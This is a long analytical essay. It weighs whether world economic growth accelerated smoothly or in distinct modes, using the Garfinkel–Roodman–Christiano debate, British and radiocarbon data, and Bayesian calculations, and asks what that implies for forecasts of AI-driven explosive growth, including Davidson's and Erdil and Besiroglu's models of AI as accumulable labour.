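*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel collected several datasets, including archaeological ones that he believed economists hadn't analysed before, and found very little support for the claim. He concentrated on figures from before the industrial revolution, since nobody disputes that the growth rate rose around then. Using population in place of output, he fitted the accelerating-growth equation to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The confidence interval for B, which is zero when growth is exponential, ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so plain exponential growth is compatible with the data. When he added later figures one at a time, B didn't become clearly positive until about 1750.

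The interval is too wide to support either side. World population doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Over seven doublings, growth becomes about 11 times as fast if B is 0.5, but slows by more than 60% if B is −0.2. Garfinkel says the poor quality of the data negates his finding.

The interval does exclude a B of 1, the value in Kremer's simplest model. Roodman objected in the online discussion of the essay that this isn't the important question, because growth accelerates with any B above zero, and Garfinkel accepted the point. When Roodman fitted his own model to population figures up to 2019, he got a value of about 0.5, at the edge of Garfinkel's interval.

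### The figure for year 1

Christiano argued in the same discussion that a regression on growth rates gives too much influence to noise, and that comparing dates far apart is better. If the fivefold growth between year 0 and 1700 was the usual pace for farming societies, the preceding 10,000 years would have brought about 13,000-fold growth (5^(10,000/1,700)). Nobody thinks growth was close to that large. Multiplying McEvedy and Jones's population totals by Maddison's incomes, and assuming an income of $400 in 10,000 BCE, gives about 50-fold growth in GWP over those 10,000 years.

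But growth between 1500 and 1700 may already belong to the transition to industry, so a fair test of the farming mode should stop at 1500. Christiano noted that if output only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth for the earlier period, which is much more plausible. The answer then depends on how large the economy was in year 1. With the figures above, GWP roughly tripled between then and 1500. The table shows what happens if the estimate for year 1 is too low:

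| True output in year 1 | Growth from year 1 to 1500 | Growth over the previous 10,000 years at that pace | Growth over the previous 10,000 years from the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 3.0-fold | about 1,500-fold | 50-fold |
| 25% higher | 2.4-fold | about 340-fold | 62-fold |
| 56% higher | 1.9-fold | 78-fold | 78-fold |
| 75% higher | 1.7-fold | 36-fold | 87-fold |

In the first row, growth sped up a great deal. If true output was 56% higher than the estimate, growth didn't speed up at all, and if output was 75% higher, growth slowed down. HYDE reports an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for its year 1 population figures, so errors of this size are possible.

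Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. But he thought that discarding them also removes evidence against his view, because growth in that period was slower than a smoothly accelerating model would predict. He also argued that the better data since 1500 favour his view, because growth rose over several centuries and a model with three constant growth rates fits that rise badly.

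Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years could take almost any shape. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population in the rest of the world at about this time, and a one-time gain like this is weak evidence about how growth usually proceeds. Even the later figures are less reliable than they look. As recently as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

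### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also make rough estimates of ancient populations by counting the radiocarbon-dated samples from each century, since more people leave behind more charcoal, seeds and bones. Garfinkel found that these counts often surge within a particular millennium, at different times in different regions. The researchers who compiled them usually attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming in that region. Roodman called this his favourite part of the essay because it suggests that the agricultural revolution brought distinct accelerations in various regions, as the industrial revolution did later.

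Christiano was less convinced. He had fitted similar curves to simulated economies that grew continuously with random shocks, and he found that two unrelated exponential curves joined together often matched those economies also. He also suspected that researchers dated the start of intensive farming by looking for when population began to rise, in which case the match proves nothing. People who settle down also leave different remains, so the number of samples can change even if the population doesn't. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two readings.

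Some of the archaeological evidence fits neither reading well. Radiocarbon records suggest that early farming populations in Europe grew no faster than foraging populations in Wyoming and Colorado at the same time, though both readings treat farming as the start of faster growth. Before farming, regional populations were often flat, went through cycles or collapsed. These patterns are hard to reconcile with either a steady hunting mode or a smooth acceleration, unless the ups and downs of different regions cancelled out.

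Christiano thought that only China's population series could count as evidence on its own, and that this series was compatible with continuous acceleration, given a reasonable amount of noise.

### Output in 1820

Much of this argument consists of people judging by eye whether a curve fits the data. Roodman's objection to unspecified error terms applies to all such judgments. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent. A wrong curve tends to violate this by running too low for decades and then too high for decades, so long runs of errors in one direction are a warning sign even when every error is small.

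Roodman found a similar warning sign when he tested his own model. He fitted it to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and found that actual output in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with the model's prediction. The p-value was about 0.1, so a result this extreme would occur about one time in ten if the model were right. That is unremarkable by itself, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also high, and each figure lay further up its predicted range than the one before. Roodman concludes that the series contains episodes his model can't explain as independent shocks, and he wrote in reply to Garfinkel that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

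The 1820 figure is modest evidence for separate modes. Suppose that in a model of random phases, each doubling of GWP has a 12% chance of bringing a transition, and that any transition would push output into the top tenth of the range Roodman's model predicted. GWP roughly doubled between 1700 and 1820, so the chance of landing in the top tenth is 12% plus a tenth of the remaining 88%, or about 21%. Under Roodman's model the chance is 10%, which gives a Bayes factor of about 2 in favor of random phases. The factor would be higher for a model that had predicted a transition around that date in advance, but nobody had such a model in 1700.

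### The cost of extra parameters

Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters, and Roodman's has four. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Christiano argued that a forecaster has to be unsure about every parameter, so each exact version of Hanson's model starts with a lower probability than each exact version of Roodman's.

Suppose each parameter can take ten distinguishable values. A model with eight parameters then has 100 million possible versions, and a model with four has 10,000. If a forecaster thinks the two kinds of model are equally likely, each eight-parameter version starts with one ten-thousandth of the probability of each four-parameter version. If only one version of each kind fits well, the data must be 10,000 times more probable under the eight-parameter version for the two to end up equally probable.

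Defenders of separate modes can reply that the penalty applies to Hanson's equation and not to the general idea of separate modes. The random-phase model in the previous section has five adjustable numbers, which reduces the penalty in this example from 10,000 to 10. Garfinkel adds that simplicity is only one consideration. He would be surprised if one equation with fixed numbers described foragers, farmers and industrial workers, because they lived so differently.

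A fairer comparison would refit both kinds of model at hundred-year intervals in the historical data, using only data from before each date, and compare the probability each assigned to what happened next. Roodman's model might well do better overall and still be worse at estimating the chance of a sudden jump, which is what matters for explosive growth. To test that, one could compare the probability each model assigned, at each date, to GWP growing more than eightfold in the time its last doubling had taken. But this has happened at most twice, and both cases depend on guesses about early output, so the result would mostly depend on how each model was set up.

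### When Britain changed

If there was a distinct transition to industry, British data should show when it happened, because Britain industrialised first and its records are unusually good. British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century.

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the growth-mode reading. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in a little under 120 years, whereas Hanson's farming mode takes 909. If Britain was still in the farming mode until 1781, it grew about eight times faster than that mode's rate for three centuries. If it had already left that mode by 1476, the transition began long before factories or steam engines. Recovery from the Black Death explains some of this growth, but growth was also fast when measured from the peak before the plague. The rate also varied within each period. It was close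 to 1% around 1781 and exceeded 3% at times in the twentieth century.

One possible compromise is a transition that began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around the close of the Napoleonic Wars. Income per person breaks from its earlier trend in the mid-seventeenth century, but total output doesn't, so the break may reflect the Civil War's effect on the population. On balance, the total output figures favour gradual acceleration.

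*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity from English wages between 1250 and 1870. Plague can raise wages by making workers scarce, even if productivity has not changed. After adjusting for this, the paper finds no productivity growth before 1600. In the working-paper version, productivity then grew by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. On these estimates, the growth in output between 1476 and 1600 did not come from better methods and was probably mostly a recovery in population.

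The 1600 date changed less across drafts than the growth rates did. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gave 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810, while another version of the paper gave 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770.

Three and a half centuries of zero productivity growth followed by a definite start look more like a new mode than a smooth acceleration, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If world output tripled between the years 1 and 1500, it grew by about 0.7% per decade, and most of that was population growth. Smooth acceleration would therefore also have meant very slow productivity growth before 1600, which would be hard to tell from zero when plagues were moving wages up and down. The industrial revolution also looks less abrupt in the productivity estimates than in the output figures, because Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of its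 faster output growth to the declining importance of land in production, and less to faster productivity growth.

Garfinkel used an account by the economic historian Robert Allen to explain how a slow build-up could still lead to a distinct change. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable. Once people were doing this routinely, growth could sustain itself. Christiano answered that if growth had already sped up a great deal before this tipping point, a forecaster should want to explain that earlier acceleration. He also thought that a transition with more causes should be expected to be more gradual, unless there is a reason for them all to change together.

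### Opposite readings of similar data

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, divides the long population record into periods that follow different equations. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. The growth rate then rose, but only mildly. In Yakovenko's equation, the rate in 1693 was about two and a half times what it had been at the start. Around that year the growth rate roughly quadrupled. From 1700 to 2000, population followed a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2030, similar to the one von Foerster and colleagues had found. If the earlier curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive now.

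This result partly supports each side, since growth accelerated before 1700 and then jumped. The jump matters more for the size of today's population. Yakovenko attributes it to the industrial revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, citing a close match between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. But Garfinkel points out that coal didn't matter much to the economy until the nineteenth century, so it can't have started a worldwide change around 1693.

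Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Nielsen finds three periods of hyperbolic growth, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 and from 1400 to 1950. The last period includes the date of Yakovenko's jump, and Nielsen denies that population ever took off from stagnation.

Neither result is good evidence about the years before 1500. Yakovenko takes all figures before 1800 from HYDE, which relies partly on McEvedy and Jones, so the early exponential curve may just reproduce their assumption of constant growth. HYDE also fills in figures for dates that nobody has estimated. Roodman left HYDE's population figures out of his analysis because filling gaps makes a series look as if it contains more information than it does.

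### Five regions cut off from each other

Kremer tested the link between population and progress without relying on ancient growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated five populations, one in Eurasia and Africa together and the others in the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them.

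The regions do rank in that order. Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology around 1500. The Americas had farming and large cities. Australians lived by foraging, Tasmanians foraged with simpler tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If the order were random, the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 120.

There are other explanations, though. Larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The geographer Jared Diamond argues that crops and techniques spread more easily east to west than north to south, where the climate changes more. Roodman notes that, on Diamond's account, this difficulty kept sub-Saharan Africa isolated from Eurasia for a long time, which makes it doubtful that the two belong together as one region. Very small groups may also lose skills when the few people who have them die. That would explain Tasmania and Flinders Island,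 but it wouldn't show that a population of 400 million innovates faster than one of 200 million.

Even if Kremer's explanation is right, it doesn't favour a smooth curve over separate modes. Hanson suggests that larger economies have more chances to discover a new mode, which would produce the same ranking. Separate growth records for each region would be a better test, but Roodman found too little data for that test. Eurasia makes up most of the world total anyway, and McEvedy and Jones give figures for the Americas at only seven dates before 1500.

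### What remains possible

We can safely reject constant growth over the whole record without relying on the ancient figures. World output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion in Roodman's series. If it had always grown by 3% a year, it would have been $400 around 1140, enough to keep one person alive. The data also count against growth in strict proportion to size throughout the pre-industrial period, and the British record is evidence against a jump to modern growth within a few decades.

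Growth may have accelerated smoothly, with B around 0.5, or it may have held a constant rate through the farming era and then gone through a transition that took two or three centuries. The evidence for each is weak, so someone who began with even odds should stay fairly close to them. Christiano leans towards continuous acceleration, while Garfinkel considers a distinct transition at least about as plausible. Roodman, whose model is smooth, finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all over.

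## How the burden of proof differs between the two pictures

In a note in Cold Takes, Karnofsky concludes that it matters little for forecasting whether past growth accelerated smoothly or in separate modes. His best guess is that past growth fits the accelerating pattern reasonably well, though ambiguously. Even if better data showed distinct growth modes, he would deny that predictions of transformative AI carry a very high burden of proof, since both pictures leave a future growth explosion plausible. He adds that the case would be "a bit weaker" if it had to rely on modes.

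Part of that weakness is theoretical. Most mainstream growth models, he notes, imply that growth would explode if machines did all research and all production. If growth rose with the size of the economy in the past, that would be evidence that this kind of feedback works outside the models. A history of separate growth modes would remove that support without refuting the models.

### What Karnofsky's reply assumes

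To answer the argument from steady growth using history alone, Karnofsky needs four premises:

- Growth has become much faster before.
- It could do so again.
- It could do so by 2100.
- The new rate could be above 30% a year.

In both pictures, growth has become much faster before, but they differ on whether a further rise is the default. If growth depends on the size of the economy and the scale effect B is 0.55, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. A further rise then requires nothing new, so a sceptic has to explain why the link between size and growth has broken. If history is instead a sequence of growth modes, the growth rate stays the same until something new starts another mode, and past transitions are only a reason to ask whether another is possible.

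If the industrial revolution was a one-off, it may not be evidence that growth will jump again. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports that most prominent economic historians, as far as he can tell, think a barrier was removed or a new feedback loop began. One possible barrier is a shortage of energy. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. A barrier like that can be removed only once, and its removal is no reason to expect a second jump unless something else is now holding growth back. Something else could be, since removable barriers can have very large effects. Garfinkel notes that for much of South Korea's history, its growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's, mainly because the two countries had different institutions.

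The accelerating picture also gives a rough date for 30% growth, which would arrive around 2081 if growth is 3% in 2026 and B is 0.55. The growth-mode picture gives no such date. Roodman objected in the same discussion that a sum of exponentials makes growth depend on the date and not on the state of the economy. He also said he had seen no simple theory that produces growth in episodes. A forecaster who believes in modes therefore has to count past transitions. The earlier counts put the chance of another by 2100 between about 1% and 31%, depending on whether one counts years or doublings.

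The case for a large next rise in growth is stronger if growth comes in modes than if it accelerates smoothly. Cold Takes quotes an example from Hanson of a "slow" new mode, in which output doubles every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, which is already explosive. Twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode has had, would take only forty years and make output about a million times larger. An economy that accelerates smoothly would have to pass through growth rates of 5%, 10% and 20% first, and it could stall at any of them.

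Each premise is therefore possible in both pictures, which is enough to support Karnofsky's claim that an explosion is plausible. The size of the burden depends on how probable the premises are, and the last 150 years matter a great deal in judging that.

### What steady growth does to each picture

World output has doubled about five times since 1900. With B at 0.55, those doublings should have made growth nearly seven times as fast, but the rate is still about 3% a year.

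Karnofsky suggests that the steady period could be a "blip" that will end when new technology restores the feedback that used to speed up growth. If something did stop that feedback, the important question is whether AI could restart it. But a forecaster who has no such explanation, and who believes that the growth rate simply rises with output, has to attribute five doublings of steady growth to chance, which is strong evidence against that belief.

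The modes picture needs no special explanation for long stretches of steady growth, because each mode is such a stretch. If the chance of a transition is 12% per doubling, as the earlier count suggests, three doublings pass without one 68% of the time and five about half the time, so steady growth is only weak evidence against modes. But the picture fits steady growth this easily because it predicts little about when the next transition will come. It is compatible with a transition in 2040 and with none for another 300 years, which limits its use to anyone predicting an explosion.

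### A calculation with invented figures

The following figures are invented but close to the range of earlier estimates. A forecaster considers three hypotheses. The first is that growth has settled near its present rate, however it got there. The second is that growth still tends to rise with output. The third is that history is a series of growth modes that may or may not continue.

The forecaster gives these hypotheses weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 1%, 60% and 20% if each is true. Multiplying each weight by its chance gives 0.5, 15 and 5 percentage points, for a total of about 20%. Acceleration contributes 15 of those points, or nearly three-quarters of the total.

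These weights have to be the ones the forecaster would have chosen before looking at the recent steady growth, or the same evidence would count twice. Suppose this steadiness was certain if growth has settled, 10% likely under acceleration and 70% likely under modes. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each weight by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Likelihood of steady growth | Weight after | Chance of explosion | Contribution to total |
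|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth has settled | 50% | 1 | 71% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Acceleration | 25% | 0.1 | 4% | 60% | 2.1 points |
| Modes | 25% | 0.7 | 25% | 20% | 5.0 points |

The total probability falls from about 20% to just under 8%, and nearly two-thirds of what remains comes from growth modes. Raising it to 50% now takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 12, up from 4. MacAskill treats one barely significant trial as a factor of 3, so this is equivalent to between two and three such trials, if they are independent. That is a real burden, but much lower than the sceptic's argument requires.

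Different starting weights change the result as follows:

| Settled / acceleration / modes | Total before | Total after | Bayes factor to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 20.5% | 7.9% | 12 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 30.5% | 6.4% | 15 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 10.5% | 8.8% | 10 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 40.2% | 16.5% | 5 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 48 |

The rows that leave out one picture bear on Karnofsky's remark that modes make a weaker case. The remark is clearly right before the update, when acceleration gives 30.5% and modes give 10.5%. After the update, modes give slightly more. That order depends on how strongly steady growth counts against acceleration, and it switches back if the likelihood is above about 0.15 instead of 0.1. Someone who thinks that growth drifts slowly back towards its long-run trend might well choose a higher likelihood.

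Karnofsky's broader claim is more robust. Even if steady growth had completely ruled out acceleration, the total probability of an explosion in the main example would still be about 6%. To reduce that to 1 in 1,000, a forecaster would have to be certain that settled growth never explodes and give growth modes a weight of less than half a per cent. The historical data are far too poor to support that much confidence.

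The total now depends most on the 20% chance of an explosion under the growth-modes picture. Changing that number to 5% lowers the total to about 4%, and changing it to 40% raises the total to about 13%. It is also the least well supported number in the calculation, because it rests on two past transitions and a guess about whether there will be a third.

### Reasons to think the steps are over

Davidson puts the burden of proof on anyone who accepts that growth has risen in steps but still rules out explosive growth. They must explain why steps occurred in the past but no more will come. Being unable to imagine a cause is no better an answer here than it was for 30% growth, and people have proposed possible causes, including Hanson's digital economy that doubles every month.

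This is a good reply to someone who says another step is impossible. It is less effective against someone who gives it a 2% chance, because they only need to show that steps are rare, not that they have ended. Two in 12,000 years can reasonably count as rare.

Some writers do offer an explanation. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, endorses an argument that the statistician Cosma Shalizi made in 2010 and called a "semi-crank pet notion". People who expect a "singularity" usually mean a time when technology changes too fast for anyone to predict what follows, and when machines and vast information systems transform human life. Shalizi argues that this has already happened. Railways and telegraphs overcame distance, and markets and bureaucracies became enormous, inhuman systems for processing information. He dates its end to 1918.

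DeLong supports the argument with economic detail. Before 1800, he writes, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. Since then, machines have taken over most of the farming, weaving, digging and building that used to occupy nearly everyone, and people in rich countries mainly teach, heal, care for and entertain each other. He thinks we may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. Other countries have yet to follow, and he expected that to take much of the next two centuries. In 2013, only about 10% of the world's population lived in countries with an average income above $20,000.

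This is a coherent reason to expect the standard story, since most workers can leave farming only once. But it shows only that one particular transformation can't be repeated, which is little evidence about whether a different one could follow. The move from foraging to farming couldn't be repeated either, and industry still came after it. The dates also fit poorly with a claim about growth rates, because the world growth rate kept rising for about four decades after 1918.

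A participant in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* suggested a more general explanation. There may be only so many transformative innovations, and people may have found most of them in the past 200 years. Growth would then fall towards zero as they ran out. That would meet Davidson's demand, but nobody knows how many such innovations are left.

### Two opponents who end up close together

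Garfinkel concludes from the data that there is less reason to expect a growth explosion than people might think. He also distrusts extrapolation. He argues that when a quantity's growth rate has recently risen a lot, the simplest curve that fits is often an accelerating one. Such a curve usually forecasts badly, he says, because the rise was a one-time change of phase. He doesn't count cases to support this, but the 1960 population forecast is a good example of such a failure.

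He rejects extra confidence in an explosion but does not rule one out. He says that on either view of history "we should make sure to have our seatbelts buckled."

Christiano defends continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, but when he extrapolates from history to whether an explosion will come soon, his answer is "maybe, maybe not". He adds that this wouldn't change even if Garfinkel persuaded him on every point they dispute. He still thinks the most likely course is that acceleration eventually continues, though he doesn't think any specific version of this is very likely. He uses history to weaken the assumption that the future will be like the recent past, an assumption he might otherwise take very seriously, and then looks at what is happening in technology.

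Two people who read the same historical record in opposite ways both reject a very high burden of proof, and neither thinks history alone meets even a moderate one.

### Small chances of enormous output

Roodman draws a different lesson from the uncertainty. His model of accelerating growth has a fat-tailed distribution, in which extremely large outcomes are likely enough to make the expected value of future output (its probability-weighted average) infinite. He argues that even someone who mostly believes a conventional forecast, such as the one he describes in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, gets an infinite expected value by giving this model a tiny weight.

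The argument still has some force even if output must stay finite. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the world economy in 2100 will be six times its present size and a 1% chance that it will be 10,000 times as large, about what 35 years of 30% annual growth would produce. Expected output is then 106 times today's, and the unlikely case accounts for about 94% of it. If the unlikely case has only a 0.1% chance, expected output is 16 times today's, and that case still accounts for most of it.

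But in both examples the most likely outcome is still a sixfold increase, and the chance of an explosion is only 1% or 0.1%. With an infinite expected value, a weight of one in a billion would work as well as one in ten, so we can't use the argument to work out which weight is right. A 10,000-fold increase in output also isn't necessarily 10,000 times as good, or good at all. Roodman's point is a reason to take unlikely explosions seriously when deciding what to prepare for. It lowers the burden of proof for acting on a forecast, though we would still need just as much evidence to believe the forecast.

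### How much ignorance can justify

In Davidson's ignorance story, we may not know why growth once rose or why it has since been steady. Davidson argues that ruling out explosive growth would mean rejecting every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do if we don't understand past growth.

Getting a probability from a position of ignorance is just as hard. Suppose someone thinks future growth could be anything from 0.3% to 300% a year. The chance of growth above 30% is 90% if every percentage point is equally likely, but one in three if every tenfold range is equally likely. Both calculations assume the forecaster knows nothing, and neither deserves much trust.

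Past accelerations somewhat narrow the range for the probability of another by 2100, to between 1% (counting by years) and 31% (counting by doublings). A forecaster who puts 30% weight on doublings gets 10%, and one who weights the two counts equally gets 16%. Someone who knows only how often growth has sped up might therefore defend 1%, 10% or 31% as "not ruling it out", depending on how much they trust each count. If half of all accelerations are explosive, the equal-weight estimate implies about an 8% chance of an explosion.

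A figure around that level seems reasonable for a forecaster who doesn't know why growth changes. A forecaster who says one per cent has to be fairly confident that counting by years is better. Reaching thirty per cent takes confidence that counting by doublings is better, and also an assumption that nearly every acceleration is explosive.

The same ignorance supports a forecast of stagnation at least as well as one of explosive growth. World growth would have to rise tenfold to reach 30% a year, but only halve to reach 1.5%. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that the gains from any single improvement are finite. Tractors, for example, raise output until every farm that can use one has one. Apparent exponential growth is a long series of such gains, and it will level off if new ones come too slowly. Christiano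 likewise thinks that decades of slower growth should raise the probability of stagnation. But the long-run trend has been upward, and earlier standstills, such as the one between 1200 and 1400, ended.

Davidson gives explosive growth a chance of roughly 30%. He gives a 40% chance that growth will be near or below 1.5% a year for the rest of the century, and a 25% chance that it will stay between 1.5% and 5%. He bases these figures partly on specific arguments, not on ignorance alone. He puts the chance of AI that can do any job a top remote worker can do by 2080 at about 45%, and the chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth at about 60%, which together account for 27 of the 30 points. If no such AI arrives, he gives explosive growth a chance of only 2%, though he thinks 5–10% could be reasonable. He keeps that figure low because he gives a lot of weight to one explanation of why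 growth used to accelerate.

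## Whether AI would restore the cause of past acceleration

Davidson favours the explanation that growth accelerated while more output led to more people, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. If so, steady growth since the late nineteenth century is little evidence about an economy in which the cause of acceleration has returned. A forecaster who uses this argument has to show both that population was the cause and that AI would have the same effect.

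### Inputs that grow with output

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in every growth model, because people invest part of what they produce in new machines and buildings. For most of history labour was accumulable too, since more food kept more children alive. So was technology, because more people had more ideas.

As in Roodman's earlier example, doubling labour and capital doubles output without any change in technology, and doubling technology as well raises output further. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. When all these inputs can be accumulated, the extra output leads to still more of them, and growth speeds up.

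Two equations show when this happens:

output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is labour and R is the amount of research. In the second equation, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. A permanent 1 per cent rise in research eventually raises technology by λ/φ per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a value of about 0.32 for this ratio, from a study of US productivity.

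Suppose output rises by 1%, and every accumulable input then rises by 1% as well. The table shows how much further output this produces:

| Source of further output | Labour fixed | Labour accumulable |
|---|---|---|
| More capital | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Better technology from more research | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| More labour | 0 | 0.70% |
| Total | 0.62% | 1.32% |

Growth accelerates when the total exceeds 1, because each round of growth then produces a larger one. If labour is fixed, this requires λ/φ to be above 0.7, which is more than twice the estimate, so each round produces a smaller one and the feedback fades. If labour is accumulable, any value above zero is enough, and growth accelerates.

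Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate in the second case if doubling labour and capital together raised output by only a little over 60%, for instance because land was scarce.

### When richer families had fewer children

From about 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. More output still made people richer and better educated, but it no longer increased the population, so the economy moved from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

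The timing fits fairly well. Growth per person at the frontier stopped rising within a few decades of the change. Other countries went through it later, and world population growth peaked in 1968, soon after growth in gross world product stopped rising.

The equations also explain why growth has been steady since then. The number of researchers kept growing, but ideas became harder to find. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% (0.32 × 4). Output per person then grows by about 1.8%, because capital grows along with technology. In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, technical progress comes from research, but long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers.

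Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that such models explain the recent period. In these models, 2% growth depends on a growing supply of researchers, so it need not continue. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, growth in output per person would fall to about 0.5%. The same theory therefore predicts a slowdown if labour stays fixed and an acceleration if labour becomes accumulable again.

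### The knife-edge problem

Steady growth is hard to explain without assuming a steadily growing population. With labour fixed, growth in the equations is constant only if λ/φ is exactly 0.7, which makes the total in the table exactly 1. At 0.71 growth eventually becomes infinite, and at 0.69 it fades to zero. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and there is usually no reason to expect such a condition to hold. Davidson cites a 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that constant growth requires a knife-edge condition in a wide class of growth models.

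Semi-endogenous models avoid the problem only by assuming that population grows at a constant rate, another exact condition that is already failing. The economist Pietro Peretto has proposed a different solution, in which research has increasing returns but new firms keep entering the market and spread the research over more products. Competition brings in just enough firms to keep growth constant. Davidson finds it implausible that, as the model implies, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

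The knife-edge problem weakens the assumption that steady growth will continue because it has lasted so long. Davidson came to think it more likely that the steady period is a temporary phase. But that phase could just as easily precede a decline as a return to acceleration. And if most theories can't explain 150 years of steady growth without an unlikely coincidence, that is also a reason to trust them less when they predict an explosion.

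### AI as labour that investment can increase

To show how AI could reverse the transition, Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do anything a human worker can, at a lower cost. Total labour would then be the number of people plus the number of robots, and a society could increase it by investing in robots. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more goods and ideas, putting the economy back in the right-hand column of the table.

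One can also think of AI as a new kind of capital. At present, each additional machine is worth less than the last if the number of workers stays the same. If a company kept buying laptops, it would eventually have nobody left to use them. But if AI can also do the user's work, extra capital remains useful. Davidson finds that many standard models of modern growth predict an explosion once capital can replace labour well enough. This second argument doesn't depend on what happened before 1880.

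Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could reach 30% a year even if technology stopped improving, provided that AI workers are cheap. In their model, a society invests a fraction s of its output in AI workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put the cost at about $15,000 per AI worker, based on 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. At that cost, a society would have to invest about 20% of its output, which is close to what Western countries have done in the past. The required share rises to 46% at $50,000 per worker, and to all of output at $150,000. The 20% figure also depends on software using computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

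How much work AI must take over to cause explosive growth depends on the model. Many models use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity above 1 between capital and labour often leads to explosive growth, because enough capital can then replace any worker. In models that divide work into separate tasks, automating a fixed set of them raises growth only temporarily, and lasting acceleration requires continual further automation. Davidson concludes that explosive growth would need AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology into use.

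### Other reasons why acceleration may have stopped

Research may have become much less productive in the twentieth century, and if that stopped the acceleration, AI workers might not restart it. But in the equations, the loss of population feedback appears to matter more. If labour is fixed, doubling the research return from 0.32 to 0.64 raises the total only to 0.94, below the 1 needed for growth to accelerate. If labour can accumulate, the total is still about 1.03 even when the research return is a tenth of its measured value. Davidson reached the same conclusion with several models, though he thinks it reasonable to remain unsure.

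The other rival explanation is a one-time structural change. Davidson reports that most papers on very long-run growth attribute the record to a transition around the industrial revolution, not to gradual feedback. Some economists think that good institutions, such as secure property rights, are a more fundamental cause of growth than the number of people. If either explanation is right, AI would not be restoring the cause of past acceleration, and adding a billion AI workers might achieve less than the equations imply.

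Some critics also object that population-based theories falsely predict faster growth in larger countries. This objection is weak because small countries can use inventions from elsewhere.

A better objection is that the population explanation has had only one real test, and theorists knew the result when they proposed it. The models that cover both periods add a separate mechanism that makes birth rates fall once an economy matures. This addition is reasonable, because the fall in birth rates is well documented. But electricity, mass schooling and large companies appeared at about the same time, and we can't tell from a single break in the record which of these changes mattered.

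### What the explanation adds to each picture of history

The population explanation solves the main problem with the view that growth accelerated smoothly, which is that growth has been steady since 1900. The invented calculation in the previous section gave the smooth-acceleration hypothesis a starting weight of 25% and assumed that, if it were true, steady growth since 1900 would have been only 10% likely. If the hypothesis is instead that growth accelerates when labour is accumulable, that likelihood rises to about 100%, and the hypothesis ends up with a weight of 27% instead of 4%.

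But the revised hypothesis no longer predicts an explosion unless AI replaces workers in time. Davidson estimates a 45% chance of such AI by 2080 and a 60% chance of an explosion if it arrives, which lowers the chance of an explosion under this hypothesis from 60% to 27%. The total probability of an explosion still rises from about 8% to about 12%, and the Bayes factor needed to reach 50% falls from 12 to about 8. If such AI were certain to arrive, the total would be about 21%, with the other figures unchanged. Someone who thinks theorists tailored the explanation to the facts should give it a lower starting weight, which would reduce these gains.

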